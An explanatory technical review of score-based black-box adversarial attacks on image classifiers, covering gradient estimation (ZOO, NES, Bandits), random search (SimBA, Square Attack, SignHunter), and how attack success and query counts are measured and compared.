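# Black-box adversarial attacks by score queries and reinforcement learning, on images, text and clinical codes

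## What is a score-based black-box attack, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reproduce a picture of a bagel next to a copy that looks the same to people but that a neural network labels a piano. They credit the discovery of adversarial examples to Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, and add that much simpler models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, have the same weakness. Researchers build attacks partly because image classifiers are now used in systems such as automated vehicles, and partly because attacking a model is the most direct way to test a claim that it is robust.

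In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can only send it inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of a web service does. The attack is score-based if the outputs include numbers, typically a probability for every class, and the attacker uses those numbers to choose the next input. The model under attack is the victim model, and a query is one input sent to it together with the output it returns.

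Here, a score is a number in the victim model's output. It is unrelated to the score function in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. That function is the gradient of the log-density of the data.

### What the attacker sees

Attacks are easiest with white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel so that the model's error grows fastest. Black-box attackers have to work without this gradient, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) proposed sorting attacks by the information that remains. A score-based attacker still gets the class probabilities, or the raw values (logits) behind them. A decision-based attacker gets only the predicted label, such as "bagel" or "piano", which doesn't show how close the other labels scored.

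In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example using full white-box access to a surrogate, another model for the same task, and relies on the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker makes zero queries to the target while crafting the example. In practice, people combine surrogates with queries. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks on common image sets, and the best-performing score-based attacks were hybrids that used a surrogate to reduce the number of queries. Comparing a hybrid with an attack that starts without a surrogate is therefore unfair unless the comparison also counts the resources needed to obtain the surrogate.

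Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume that the attacker sees scores. Brendel and colleagues thought that real applications rarely expose them, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still calls the label-only setting the most realistic. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and concluded that most commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Only one attack in their survey explicitly targeted that situation. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to use only the top score, it beat the earlier attack but mostly lost to a method that uses only the label.

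An attacker who sees the full list of probabilities, though, has a large advantage. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) state in *Random Logit Scaling* that a good score-based attack needs dozens of queries, while a decision-based one needs thousands. Results obtained with access to every class probability are best read as a test of the model, and should be used only with caution to predict what an outsider could do to a web service.

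### Two objectives and one loss

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its true label, $x'$ for the altered input and $p_k(x')$ for the probability that the victim model gives to class $k$. An attacker can then pursue either of two goals. One is to do the most damage within a fixed allowance $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \text{loss}(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{distance}(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

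The alternative is to find the smallest change that flips the label:

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k p_k(x') \ne y.$$

Score-based attacks mostly work within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while decision-based attacks mostly search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from a query near the original image, because the label there stays the same. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies, then moves towards the original image while keeping the result misclassified. A score-based attacker can start from the original image, because the model's probabilities change long before the label does.

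To turn those movements into a single number, most score-based attacks use the margin loss, which is the probability of the true class minus that of its strongest rival:

$$L(x', y) = p_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x').$$

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula above, which the attacker tries to minimise. Others flip the sign and maximise the result. In both versions, the label changes when the value crosses zero.

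Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a bagel the probabilities bagel 0.70, piano 0.20 and loaf 0.10. The margin loss is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The attacker alters some pixels, submits the new image, and gets back 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, so the loss is now 0.06. The label is still "bagel", so a decision-based attacker would see no change, but a score-based attacker sees that the loss fell and keeps the alteration. Another alteration gives 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09. The loss is now −0.09, and the model labels the image "piano". The bagel probability alone would have been less informative, because 0.41 is not the highest probability when another class has 0.50, but it is when the other two have 0.30 and 0.29.

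The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, only one chosen wrong label $t$ counts, and the attacker instead minimises $\max_{k \ne t} p_k(x') - p_t(x')$.

A small change to the loss, such as taking logarithms of the probabilities, can greatly affect how many queries an attack needs. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9990 to the true class and 0.0005 to the runner-up, doubling the runner-up's probability barely changes the margin between them, but it lowers the margin between their logarithms by about 0.69. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested the effect of the logarithm on 200 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack, RIBA, needed 107 queries on average with the logarithm and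 579 without it.

### Budgets for pixels and for symbols

The allowance $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images it is nearly always measured by one of two distances, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. Krone and colleagues allow 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so each colour value may move by up to eight of its 255 steps. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, they allow 0.05, or about thirteen steps. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. Andriushchenko and colleagues set it at 5 for ImageNet, which is enough to move 25 colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, or to shift every value in a 224-by-224 image by about three steps. An $\ell_2$ budget of 5 and an $\ell_\infty$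 budget of 0.05 cannot be compared directly, and neither can success rates obtained under them.

A word or a diagnosis code in a patient's record can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so an attacker either replaces it or leaves it. The natural budget is therefore a maximum number $m$ of positions that may differ from the original. Each replacement must also come from a substitute set, the list of symbols allowed to stand in for the one removed. For example, if $m = 1$ and the only substitutes in the sentence "The soup was cold" are "chilly" and "lukewarm" for the last word, the attacker has just two altered sentences to try.

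Limiting the number of changed words is a weak guarantee that a text keeps its meaning, because one word can reverse a sentence. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark with twelve black-box attacks on text requests, therefore also restricts which fields the attacker may edit, forbids some edits altogether (some methods may not change digits, for instance), and checks that the altered request preserves the meaning of the original. For images, researchers assume that the true label stays the same if the altered pixels are close enough to the originals. Suya and colleagues note that the attacks they surveyed make this assumption implicitly, since success is measured against the label of the unaltered image.

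An attack also has a limit on queries, separate from its limit on changes to the input. For images, the usual limit is 10,000 queries per image, and an attack that has not succeeded by then counts as a failure.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes. Krone and colleagues attack only images that the victim model classifies correctly, which on CIFAR-10 meant 9,498 of the 10,000 test images. This is the usual practice, because counting images the model already gets wrong would inflate the success rate. One of their ImageNet models, Inception-v3, misclassifies about 23% of its test images without any attack, so an attack that did nothing would score about 23% if those images counted as successes.

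Some studies instead report robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model still gets right under attack. It equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. For example, Inception-v3 has an accuracy of 77.3%, and RIBA succeeds on 99.2% of a sample of 1,000 correctly classified images, so the model's robust accuracy is around 0.6%.

Sample size also matters when comparing success rates. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, RIBA had an 18% success rate, the same as a strong white-box attack and five percentage points higher than a simple one. Krone and colleagues ran that test on 100 images, so the five-point difference amounts to five images.

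### Counting queries, and how the average misleads

Alongside the success rate, studies usually give the mean and median number of queries. The two can differ widely because a few difficult images take most of the queries. For one version of the SimBA attack, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a mean of 1,232 queries and a median of 582. The choice of statistic can also change which attack looks better. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, RIBA has a median of 79 queries and Square Attack 102, and RIBA's abstract reports this 22.5% saving. But RIBA's mean is higher, at 311 queries against 204. In that test, RIBA is the better choice for fooling one typical image, but Square Attack would be expected to use fewer queries in total on a thousand images.

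A worse problem is that most studies compute both figures over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on every difficult image gets a misleadingly good average. Suppose two attacks are run on the same 100 images, with a cap of 10,000 queries. Attack A fools the model on the 40 easiest images and fails on the others. Attack B fools it on the same 40 with fewer queries, and also on 50 harder ones.

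| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on each of the 40 easy images | 100 | 80 |
| Queries on each of 50 harder images | fails | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 1,147 |
| Median queries, successes only | 100 | 2,000 |
| Mean queries, each failure counted as 10,000 | 6,040 | 2,032 |

Attack B is at least as good on every single image, and on the usual statistics it looks eleven times as expensive.

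Average query counts can mislead when attacks have different failure rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with a version of SimBA on Inception-v3, under the $\ell_2$ budget. SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When they recomputed the averages on the images where all the attacks in the comparison had succeeded, SimBA's average barely changed, at 647, while Square Attack's fell to 352.

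One solution is to compare attacks only on images where all of them succeed, but this discards the difficult images, on which attacks differ most. Another is to count each failure as the full query cap, as *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does in its supplement. Applied to the figures above, this gives a mean of about 3,970 queries for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack. However, the result then depends on the cap, which is a convention, and the median becomes 10,000 for any attack that fails more than half the time. The fairest presentation is probably a curve of the success rate at every query limit, which *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) plots. The curve requires no decision about how to count failures, and it shows whether one attack leads at 100 queries and another at 5,000.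 When a study reports only an average over successes, that average has to be read alongside the success rate.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Some attackers search using reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which choices work best. The *state* is the input as altered so far. An *action* is the next change, such as shifting a patch of pixels or replacing a word. The *reward* is the number the program is trained to increase, usually the fall in the victim model's score for the true label. In the bagel example, the first change lowered that score from 0.70 to 0.48, so its reward would be 0.22. An *episode* is one complete run, from the untouched input until the label flips or the budget runs out. The *policy* is a probability distribution over possible next changes, and learning adjusts it to make changes that brought high rewards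 more likely. RIBA uses a simpler version in which each action is an entire perturbation applied to the original image, so every episode lasts one step and the state never changes.

In the attacks described here, the attacker may use reinforcement learning, but the victim is usually an ordinary classifier. Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents are different. In those, the victim is a program that learned by trial and error, for instance to play a game or steer a robot, and the attacker tampers with what it observes so that it acts badly. The attacker may do this without using reinforcement learning.

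## How can an attacker estimate a gradient from scores alone?

An attacker who sees only scores can't calculate the gradient of the loss, but can estimate it by changing one colour value slightly, sending the image to the model, and seeing how much the loss changes. Estimating the full gradient this way means repeating the test for every colour value, and an image contains thousands or hundreds of thousands of them. Three attacks from 2017 and 2018, ZOO, NES and Bandits, need fewer queries.

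### One colour value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the slope for each colour value separately. The name is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using only its values and never its derivatives. Write $x'$ for the current altered image, $L(x')$ for the loss that the attacker wants to lower, and $e_i$ for an image that is 1 at colour value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The slope for that value is then approximately

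$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x' + h e_i) - L(x' - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small step. This is a finite difference. Chen and colleagues used $h = 0.0001$. If the loss is 0.50003 with the value raised and 0.49997 with it lowered, the slope is 0.00006 / 0.0002 = 0.3. A smaller step gives a more accurate slope until rounding errors in the scores swamp the difference. The step is also much finer than the 1/255 (about 0.004) between neighbouring colours in an ordinary image file, so the victim model has to accept unrounded values. (DiscreteZOO, a later attack on text, needs a replacement for this tiny step, because words have none.)

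Measuring the slope for each colour value takes two queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so its full gradient requires 6,144 queries. Inception-v3 uses images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 colour values, so one gradient requires 536,406 queries. Measuring each slope from one side only, and reusing the score of the current image, roughly halves this to 268,204 but is somewhat less accurate. An attack may need hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient.

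ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent instead of measuring the full gradient. At each iteration it picks 128 colour values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those values. Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past slopes, sets the size of each change. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and needs only one extra query per iteration, but Adam was usually faster and produced smaller changes.

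For large images, ZOO also lowers the resolution of the perturbation. The attacker designs a noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it to 299 by 299, and adds it to the original image. This leaves 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. A pattern this coarse may be unable to fool the model on difficult images, so for those ZOO starts with a coarse pattern and moves to finer ones once progress slows. At the finer resolutions, it concentrates its measurements on regions where the noise has already grown large, which tend to lie near the main object.

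Chen and colleagues first tested ZOO on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. ZOO searches for a small $\ell_2$ change that succeeds, rather than working within a fixed budget. In untargeted attacks on 200 images from each set, it succeeded every time. For targeted attacks, the researchers took 100 images from each set and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attacks per set. ZOO succeeded in 98.9% of them on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Its untargeted changes on CIFAR-10 had an average $\ell_2$ size of 0.200, against 0.180 for the white-box attack it imitates. Transfer attacks from a model trained to copy the victim did much worse, succeeding at most 11.5% of the time in the targeted CIFAR-10 test.

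ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images that the model had classified correctly, within a limit of 1,500 iterations per image. The results include iterations and running times but no query counts. At 256 queries per iteration, the limit is 384,000 queries per image. Its changes to the images were about three times as large as those of the white-box attack, though still hard to see.

The bagel that a network labels a piano also comes from this work. Chen and colleagues chose the image because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and "grand piano" because Inception-v3 gave that class a probability of only 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed when they kept the noise pattern coarse throughout. This was one deliberately difficult image, so the result gives an idea of how many queries ZOO can need but little evidence of how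 many it typically needs.

### A gradient from random samples

An attacker can also change all the pixels at once, at random, and work out from the scores which random changes helped. The mathematics behind this is a general identity about averages. Suppose a sampler draws images $z$ from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(z)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The expected loss of a sample is

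$$J(\theta) = \int L(z)\, \pi_\theta(z)\, dz.$$

The attacker wants to know how to adjust $\theta$ to lower it. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the derivative applies to that factor alone. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta(z)$ then turns the integral back into an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int L(z)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z)\, dz = \int \pi_\theta(z)\, L(z)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_\theta(z)}\, dz = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

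The last step uses the log-derivative identity (the derivative of a function's logarithm is the function's derivative divided by the function). This is useful here because the result contains no derivative of $L$. The attacker gets the losses by querying the victim model and can calculate the log-probabilities exactly because they chose the sampler.

A sampler with two possible outputs illustrates the identity. With probability $\theta$ it picks an image with loss 0.06, and otherwise one with loss 0.30. The expected loss is $0.06\,\theta + 0.30\,(1 - \theta)$, whose derivative is −0.24. In the identity, the first image contributes $\theta \times 0.06 \times 1/\theta = 0.06$ and the second contributes $(1-\theta) \times 0.30 \times (-1/(1-\theta)) = -0.30$. The sum is again −0.24, so raising $\theta$ lowers the expected loss. The identity holds even though the samples are discrete. REINFORCE,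 a basic reinforcement-learning method, uses it to train policies.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied the identity to images through natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing family of optimisation methods. Their sampler adds Gaussian noise to the current image: $z = x' + \sigma u$, where every entry of $u$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The adjustable parameter is the centre, $x'$. The log-density of a Gaussian is $-\|z - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the centre is $(z - x')/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$. The identity becomes

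$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x' + \sigma u)\, u\big].$$

The attacker draws random noise patterns, multiplies each by the loss it produced, and averages the results. This estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise, which is a slightly blurred version of the original loss. A larger noise scale $\sigma$ blurs it more. While testing a defence, Qin, Fan and colleagues found that raising $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8% (*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2021).

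With few samples, the plain average is very noisy. Suppose the loss is about 0.50, $\sigma$ is 0.001, and the slope along some pattern $u$ is 0.3. The sample then contributes about $500u + 0.3u$, and only the second part carries any information. The first part averages out to zero eventually, but an attacker with 50 samples can't wait that long. NES therefore uses antithetic sampling, which tries every noise pattern together with its exact negative:

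$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x' + \sigma u_i) - L(x' - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i.$$

The constant part cancels within each pair, leaving a finite difference like ZOO's, but taken along a random direction through all the pixels. The estimate is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the slope along it.

### How dimension degrades the estimate

The quality of the estimate depends on its angle to the true gradient $g$. The cosine of that angle is 1 for a perfect estimate and about 0 for a random guess. For small $\sigma$, the estimate is approximately

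$$\hat g \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot u_i)\, u_i.$$

Its inner product with $g$ is the average of the $n$ numbers $(g \cdot u_i)^2$, which is about $\|g\|^2$. Its length is much greater than that of $g$, though. In $d$ dimensions each $u_i$ has squared length of about $d$, and when $n$ is far below $d$ the random directions are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths simply add up. The squared length of $\hat g$ is therefore about $\|g\|^2 d/n$, and the cosine is

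$$\frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\|g\|\, \|\hat g\|} \approx \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\| \cdot \|g\| \sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}.$$

With 50 directions, the cosine is 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has $d = 3{,}072$ colour values, and 0.014 for an Inception-v3 image ($d = 268{,}203$). An attacker would need about 4,400 directions to reach 0.13 on the larger image, because the number of queries needed for a given cosine grows in proportion to $d$. Qin and colleagues derive a worst-case upper bound for a whole attack that grows even faster, with the cube of $d$.

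Measuring 50 randomly chosen colour values one by one would, on average, also give a cosine of 0.014, so random directions don't extract more information per query. But they allow a better step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the attacker moves every colour value by the same amount and needs only the sign of each slope. If the true slopes roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate with a cosine of 0.014 has the right sign for about 50.4% of the values. On an Inception-v3 image, that is about 2,300 more right signs than wrong ones. Measuring 50 single values gives the attacker 50 signs and leaves the other 268,153 unknown.

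Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (*Prior Convictions*, 2018) tested how inaccurate a gradient can be before an attack stops working. In a white-box attack, they used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the colour values and random signs for the rest, then took a single step of 0.05. The classifier got more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images wrong, though it may have got some of them wrong before the attack. NES takes many small steps, so the gradient estimate for each step can be much less accurate than the one in this test.

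In their main NES experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. After each gradient estimate, the attack moved every colour value by 0.01 according to the sign of its estimated gradient, then clipped the image back to within the budget. With a limit of a million queries, it succeeded on 99.2% of the images, using a median of 11,550 queries. The experiment used $n = 50$, which includes the mirrored patterns in the paper's text but excludes them in its pseudocode. Each step therefore took either 50 or 100 queries, and the cosine between the estimated and true gradients was 0.014 or slightly lower.

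Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. This is plausible, but they did not measure it side by side, because ZOO searches for a small $\ell_2$ change and NES works within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget. The number of queries matters to anyone who pays for each one. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median NES attack would have cost about $22, and turning the bagel into a piano with ZOO would have cost about $9,300.

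### Reusing gradients and grouping pixels

NES makes a new estimate at every step and uses no prior information about where the gradient might point. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES is close to the best possible method when no such information is available. They compare it with least squares, a standard way to recover an unknown vector from too few measurements, and prove an upper bound on the gap between the two. For an ImageNet-sized image and 100 queries, however, the bound is $1.25\,\|g\|^2$, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed $\|g\|^2$. The better reason to believe the claim is that random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the two methods give almost the same answer.

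An attacker can do better by using what it knows about the gradient in advance. Ilyas and colleagues followed NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and calculated the true gradient at each step. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last gradient is a good guess for the next one. They also found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Averaging the gradient over square tiles left it pointing in much the same direction, even when the tiles were large.

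Their Bandits attack uses both facts. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only what that action cost. The attack keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction $u$, makes two queries on either side of the guess, and updates it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, \frac{L(x' + h(v + \delta u)) - L(x' + h(v - \delta u))}{\delta h}\, u.$$

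Here $\delta$ sets how far the queries stray from the guess, $h$ is the finite-difference step and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The attack then moves the image a little against $v$ and starts the next round with the same $v$. (This is the version for $\ell_2$ budgets. The $\ell_\infty$ version updates $v$ by a different rule that keeps its entries between −1 and 1.)

If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the old guess cancels out of the difference, and each round adds to $v$ what one mirrored pair would add to an NES estimate. NES collects dozens of samples before it moves the image, whereas Bandits moves the image after every two queries and carries $v$ forward. Carrying $v$ forward works only because the gradient changes little between steps.

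Bandits uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels by giving each tile of 6 by 6 pixels a single value per colour. This leaves about 7,500 unknowns for an Inception-v3 image, so 50 random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the tiled gradient is about 0.08, up from 0.014 without tiling. The cosine with the true gradient is somewhat lower, because tiling removes detail that more queries can't recover.

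Ilyas and colleagues compared NES and Bandits in untargeted attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. On Inception-v3, they obtained these results:

| Attack | Budget | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | $\ell_\infty$ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reused gradients only | $\ell_\infty$ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
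| Bandits, reused gradients and tiles | $\ell_\infty$ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | $\ell_2$ | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, reused gradients only | $\ell_2$ | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, reused gradients and tiles | $\ell_2$ | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Reusing gradients halved the failure rate under the $\ell_\infty$ budget but made little difference under $\ell_2$, where most of the gain came from the tiles. Under $\ell_\infty$, Bandits with reused gradients alone used slightly more queries than NES when each attack was averaged over its own successes, but 30% fewer on the images where NES succeeded.

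The full version of Bandits is clearly better in this table, though by less than Ilyas and colleagues claim in their discussion. They write that it fails six times less often than NES under $\ell_\infty$ and three times less often under $\ell_2$, but the factors in the table are 4.8 and 2.2. The advantage also depended on the network attacked. On VGG16, an older network, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images under the $\ell_2$ budget, while NES failed on 11.6%. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned both attacks for Inception-v3 and kept the same settings for the other networks.

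### What later work found

Later researchers added better prior guesses. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) takes the guess from a surrogate model's gradient, which costs no queries. Each random direction becomes a mixture,

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\; r_i,$$

where $v$ is now the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, $r_i$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to it, and $\lambda$ sets how far the attacker trusts the surrogate. On an Inception-v3 image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of just 0.1 would be seven times as accurate as an NES estimate from 50 directions. The idea is still in use: *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate gradients in an attack that sees only labels. It measures the slope along each surrogate's gradient more precisely than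 along the random directions, because surrogates differ in how well they match the victim.

Some methods estimate only the sign of the gradient, which, as Li and colleagues point out, is the most important information for an attack. SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), starts with a guess for all the signs, flips them in groups, and keeps the flips that help. In three sets of $\ell_\infty$ tests on 1,000 images each, it failed on 0%, 7% and 2% of the images. A ranking of NES and Bandits from one set of these tests may not hold in another. Bandits failed on 7% of the images in one set where NES failed on 26%, but in another it failed on 95% and NES on 37%.

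*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports success rates of 38.6% for Bandits and 29.5% for NES against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, with the settings of both tuned by grid search. A white-box attack with the true gradient reached only 47.2%, so most of the failures were due to the model's robustness and not to poor gradient estimates. The two methods differed more in the number of queries they used. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 2,872 queries and Bandits averaged 520.

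Qin and colleagues compared the attacks again in 2021, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. On 1,000 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-50, NES failed on none and averaged 1,032 queries, while Bandits failed on 2% and averaged 329. In the 2018 comparison, NES had failed on 10.4% of images with the same type of network and the same query limit, so its failure rate seems to depend heavily on the settings. The saving in queries from Bandits was more consistent, at about a factor of three. But Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and estimates no gradient, also fooled the network on every image in the 2021 test, and it averaged 77 queries.

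## When does random search need fewer queries than gradient estimation?

Square Attack belongs to a family of methods called random search, which Andriushchenko and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by Rastrigin. The attacker proposes a random change $u$, queries the model once, and keeps the change if the loss fell:

$$x' \leftarrow \begin{cases} x' + u & \text{if } L(x' + u) < L(x'), \\ x' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

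Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe random search and gradient estimation as the two common ways to lower the margin loss. NES, a gradient estimation method, sends 50 or 100 slightly altered images to the model, discards them all, and then takes one step. Random search tests a full step with every query, so if half the proposed steps lower the loss, 100 queries yield about 50 steps. But it accepts those steps regardless of how far the loss falls, and the attacker learns little from a rejected proposal. Random search therefore needs fewer queries only when a typical proposal has a good chance of lowering the loss by a useful amount.

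### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, draws its proposals from an orthonormal basis, a set of directions that are all perpendicular to each other and have length 1. An attack proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a direction $q$ at random from those not yet used.
2. Add $\epsilon q$ to the image and query the model. (Here $\epsilon$ is a step size, 0.2 in the experiments.) If the probability of the true class fell, keep the change.
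3. Otherwise, try subtracting $\epsilon q$, and keep that if it helps.
4. If neither sign helps, discard the direction. Stop when the label changes.

The first sign tried works about half the time, so an update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Each accepted step is perpendicular to all the others, so after $T$ accepted steps of size $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ distance from the original is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. A step size of 0.2 therefore allows 625 accepted steps within an $\ell_2$ budget of 5.

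The simplest basis changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. SimBA-DCT instead uses the discrete cosine transform, whose directions are faint waves across the whole image, and tries the broadest waves first. On a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the wave directions, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions.

In the original untargeted test on 1,000 ImageNet images, SimBA using single-pixel changes averaged 1,665 queries and succeeded on 98.6% of the images. SimBA-DCT averaged 1,283 queries (1,232 in the paper's text) and succeeded on 97.8%. Bandits averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5%, while NES averaged 28,174 and succeeded on 85.4%.

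That advantage shrank when Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Bandits and SimBA-DCT the same $\ell_2$ budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SimBA-DCT still used fewer queries on average in its successful attacks, but on ResNet-50 it failed on 12.7% of images, compared with 6.8% for Bandits. The gap in failure rates was wider on Inception-v3. One likely reason is that SimBA cannot correct a poor step, because every later direction is perpendicular to it.

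Restricting the search to broad waves can also make some attacks fail. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for single pixels, but it still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version succeeded on all of them. There may be no better basis than the waves. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built one from the gradients of surrogate models, and it did clearly better than single pixels but no better than the waves.

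### Why the corners of the box matter

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each colour value may move by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, so the allowed images form a box around the original. If the loss is roughly linear inside the box, with slopes $g_i$, then a change $\delta$ gives

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Each term of the sum can be minimized separately by setting $\delta_i$ to $-\epsilon$ when the slope is positive and $+\epsilon$ when it is negative. The best change therefore moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, which puts the image at a corner of the box.

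Suppose an image has two colour values with slopes 0.3 and −0.1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. Moving to the best corner changes them by −0.05 and +0.05, which lowers the loss by 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.020. A step down the gradient has to keep the ratio of the slopes, so it changes the values by −0.05 and +0.017 and lowers the loss by only 0.017.

The attacker now only has to choose a sign for each colour value. The box still has $2^d$ corners for an image with $d$ colour values, but the attacker no longer needs to estimate the sizes of the slopes. Real networks aren't linear, so the best image might lie elsewhere in the box. But Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful perturbations usually sit at the corners, except where a pixel is already too dark or too bright to change by the full amount.

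### Searching over signs

SignHunter flips every sign of its initial guess and keeps the result unless the loss got worse, then does the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, and so on. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* gives an example in which all slopes have the same size and the guess is right for the first half of the signs and wrong for the second. The initial guess and the complete flip give the same loss, so SignHunter keeps the flip. Flipping the first half back then makes every sign correct after three queries, whereas testing signs one by one could take $d + 1$.

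The example strongly favours SignHunter. If the wrong signs were scattered at random, large groups would contain almost as many right signs as wrong ones, and flipping a whole group would change little. After 100 queries on an Inception-v3 image with equal slopes, SignHunter would then have about 50.5% of the signs right, the same as NES. Flipping groups helps when neighbouring values need the same sign and the initial guess also gives them the same sign.

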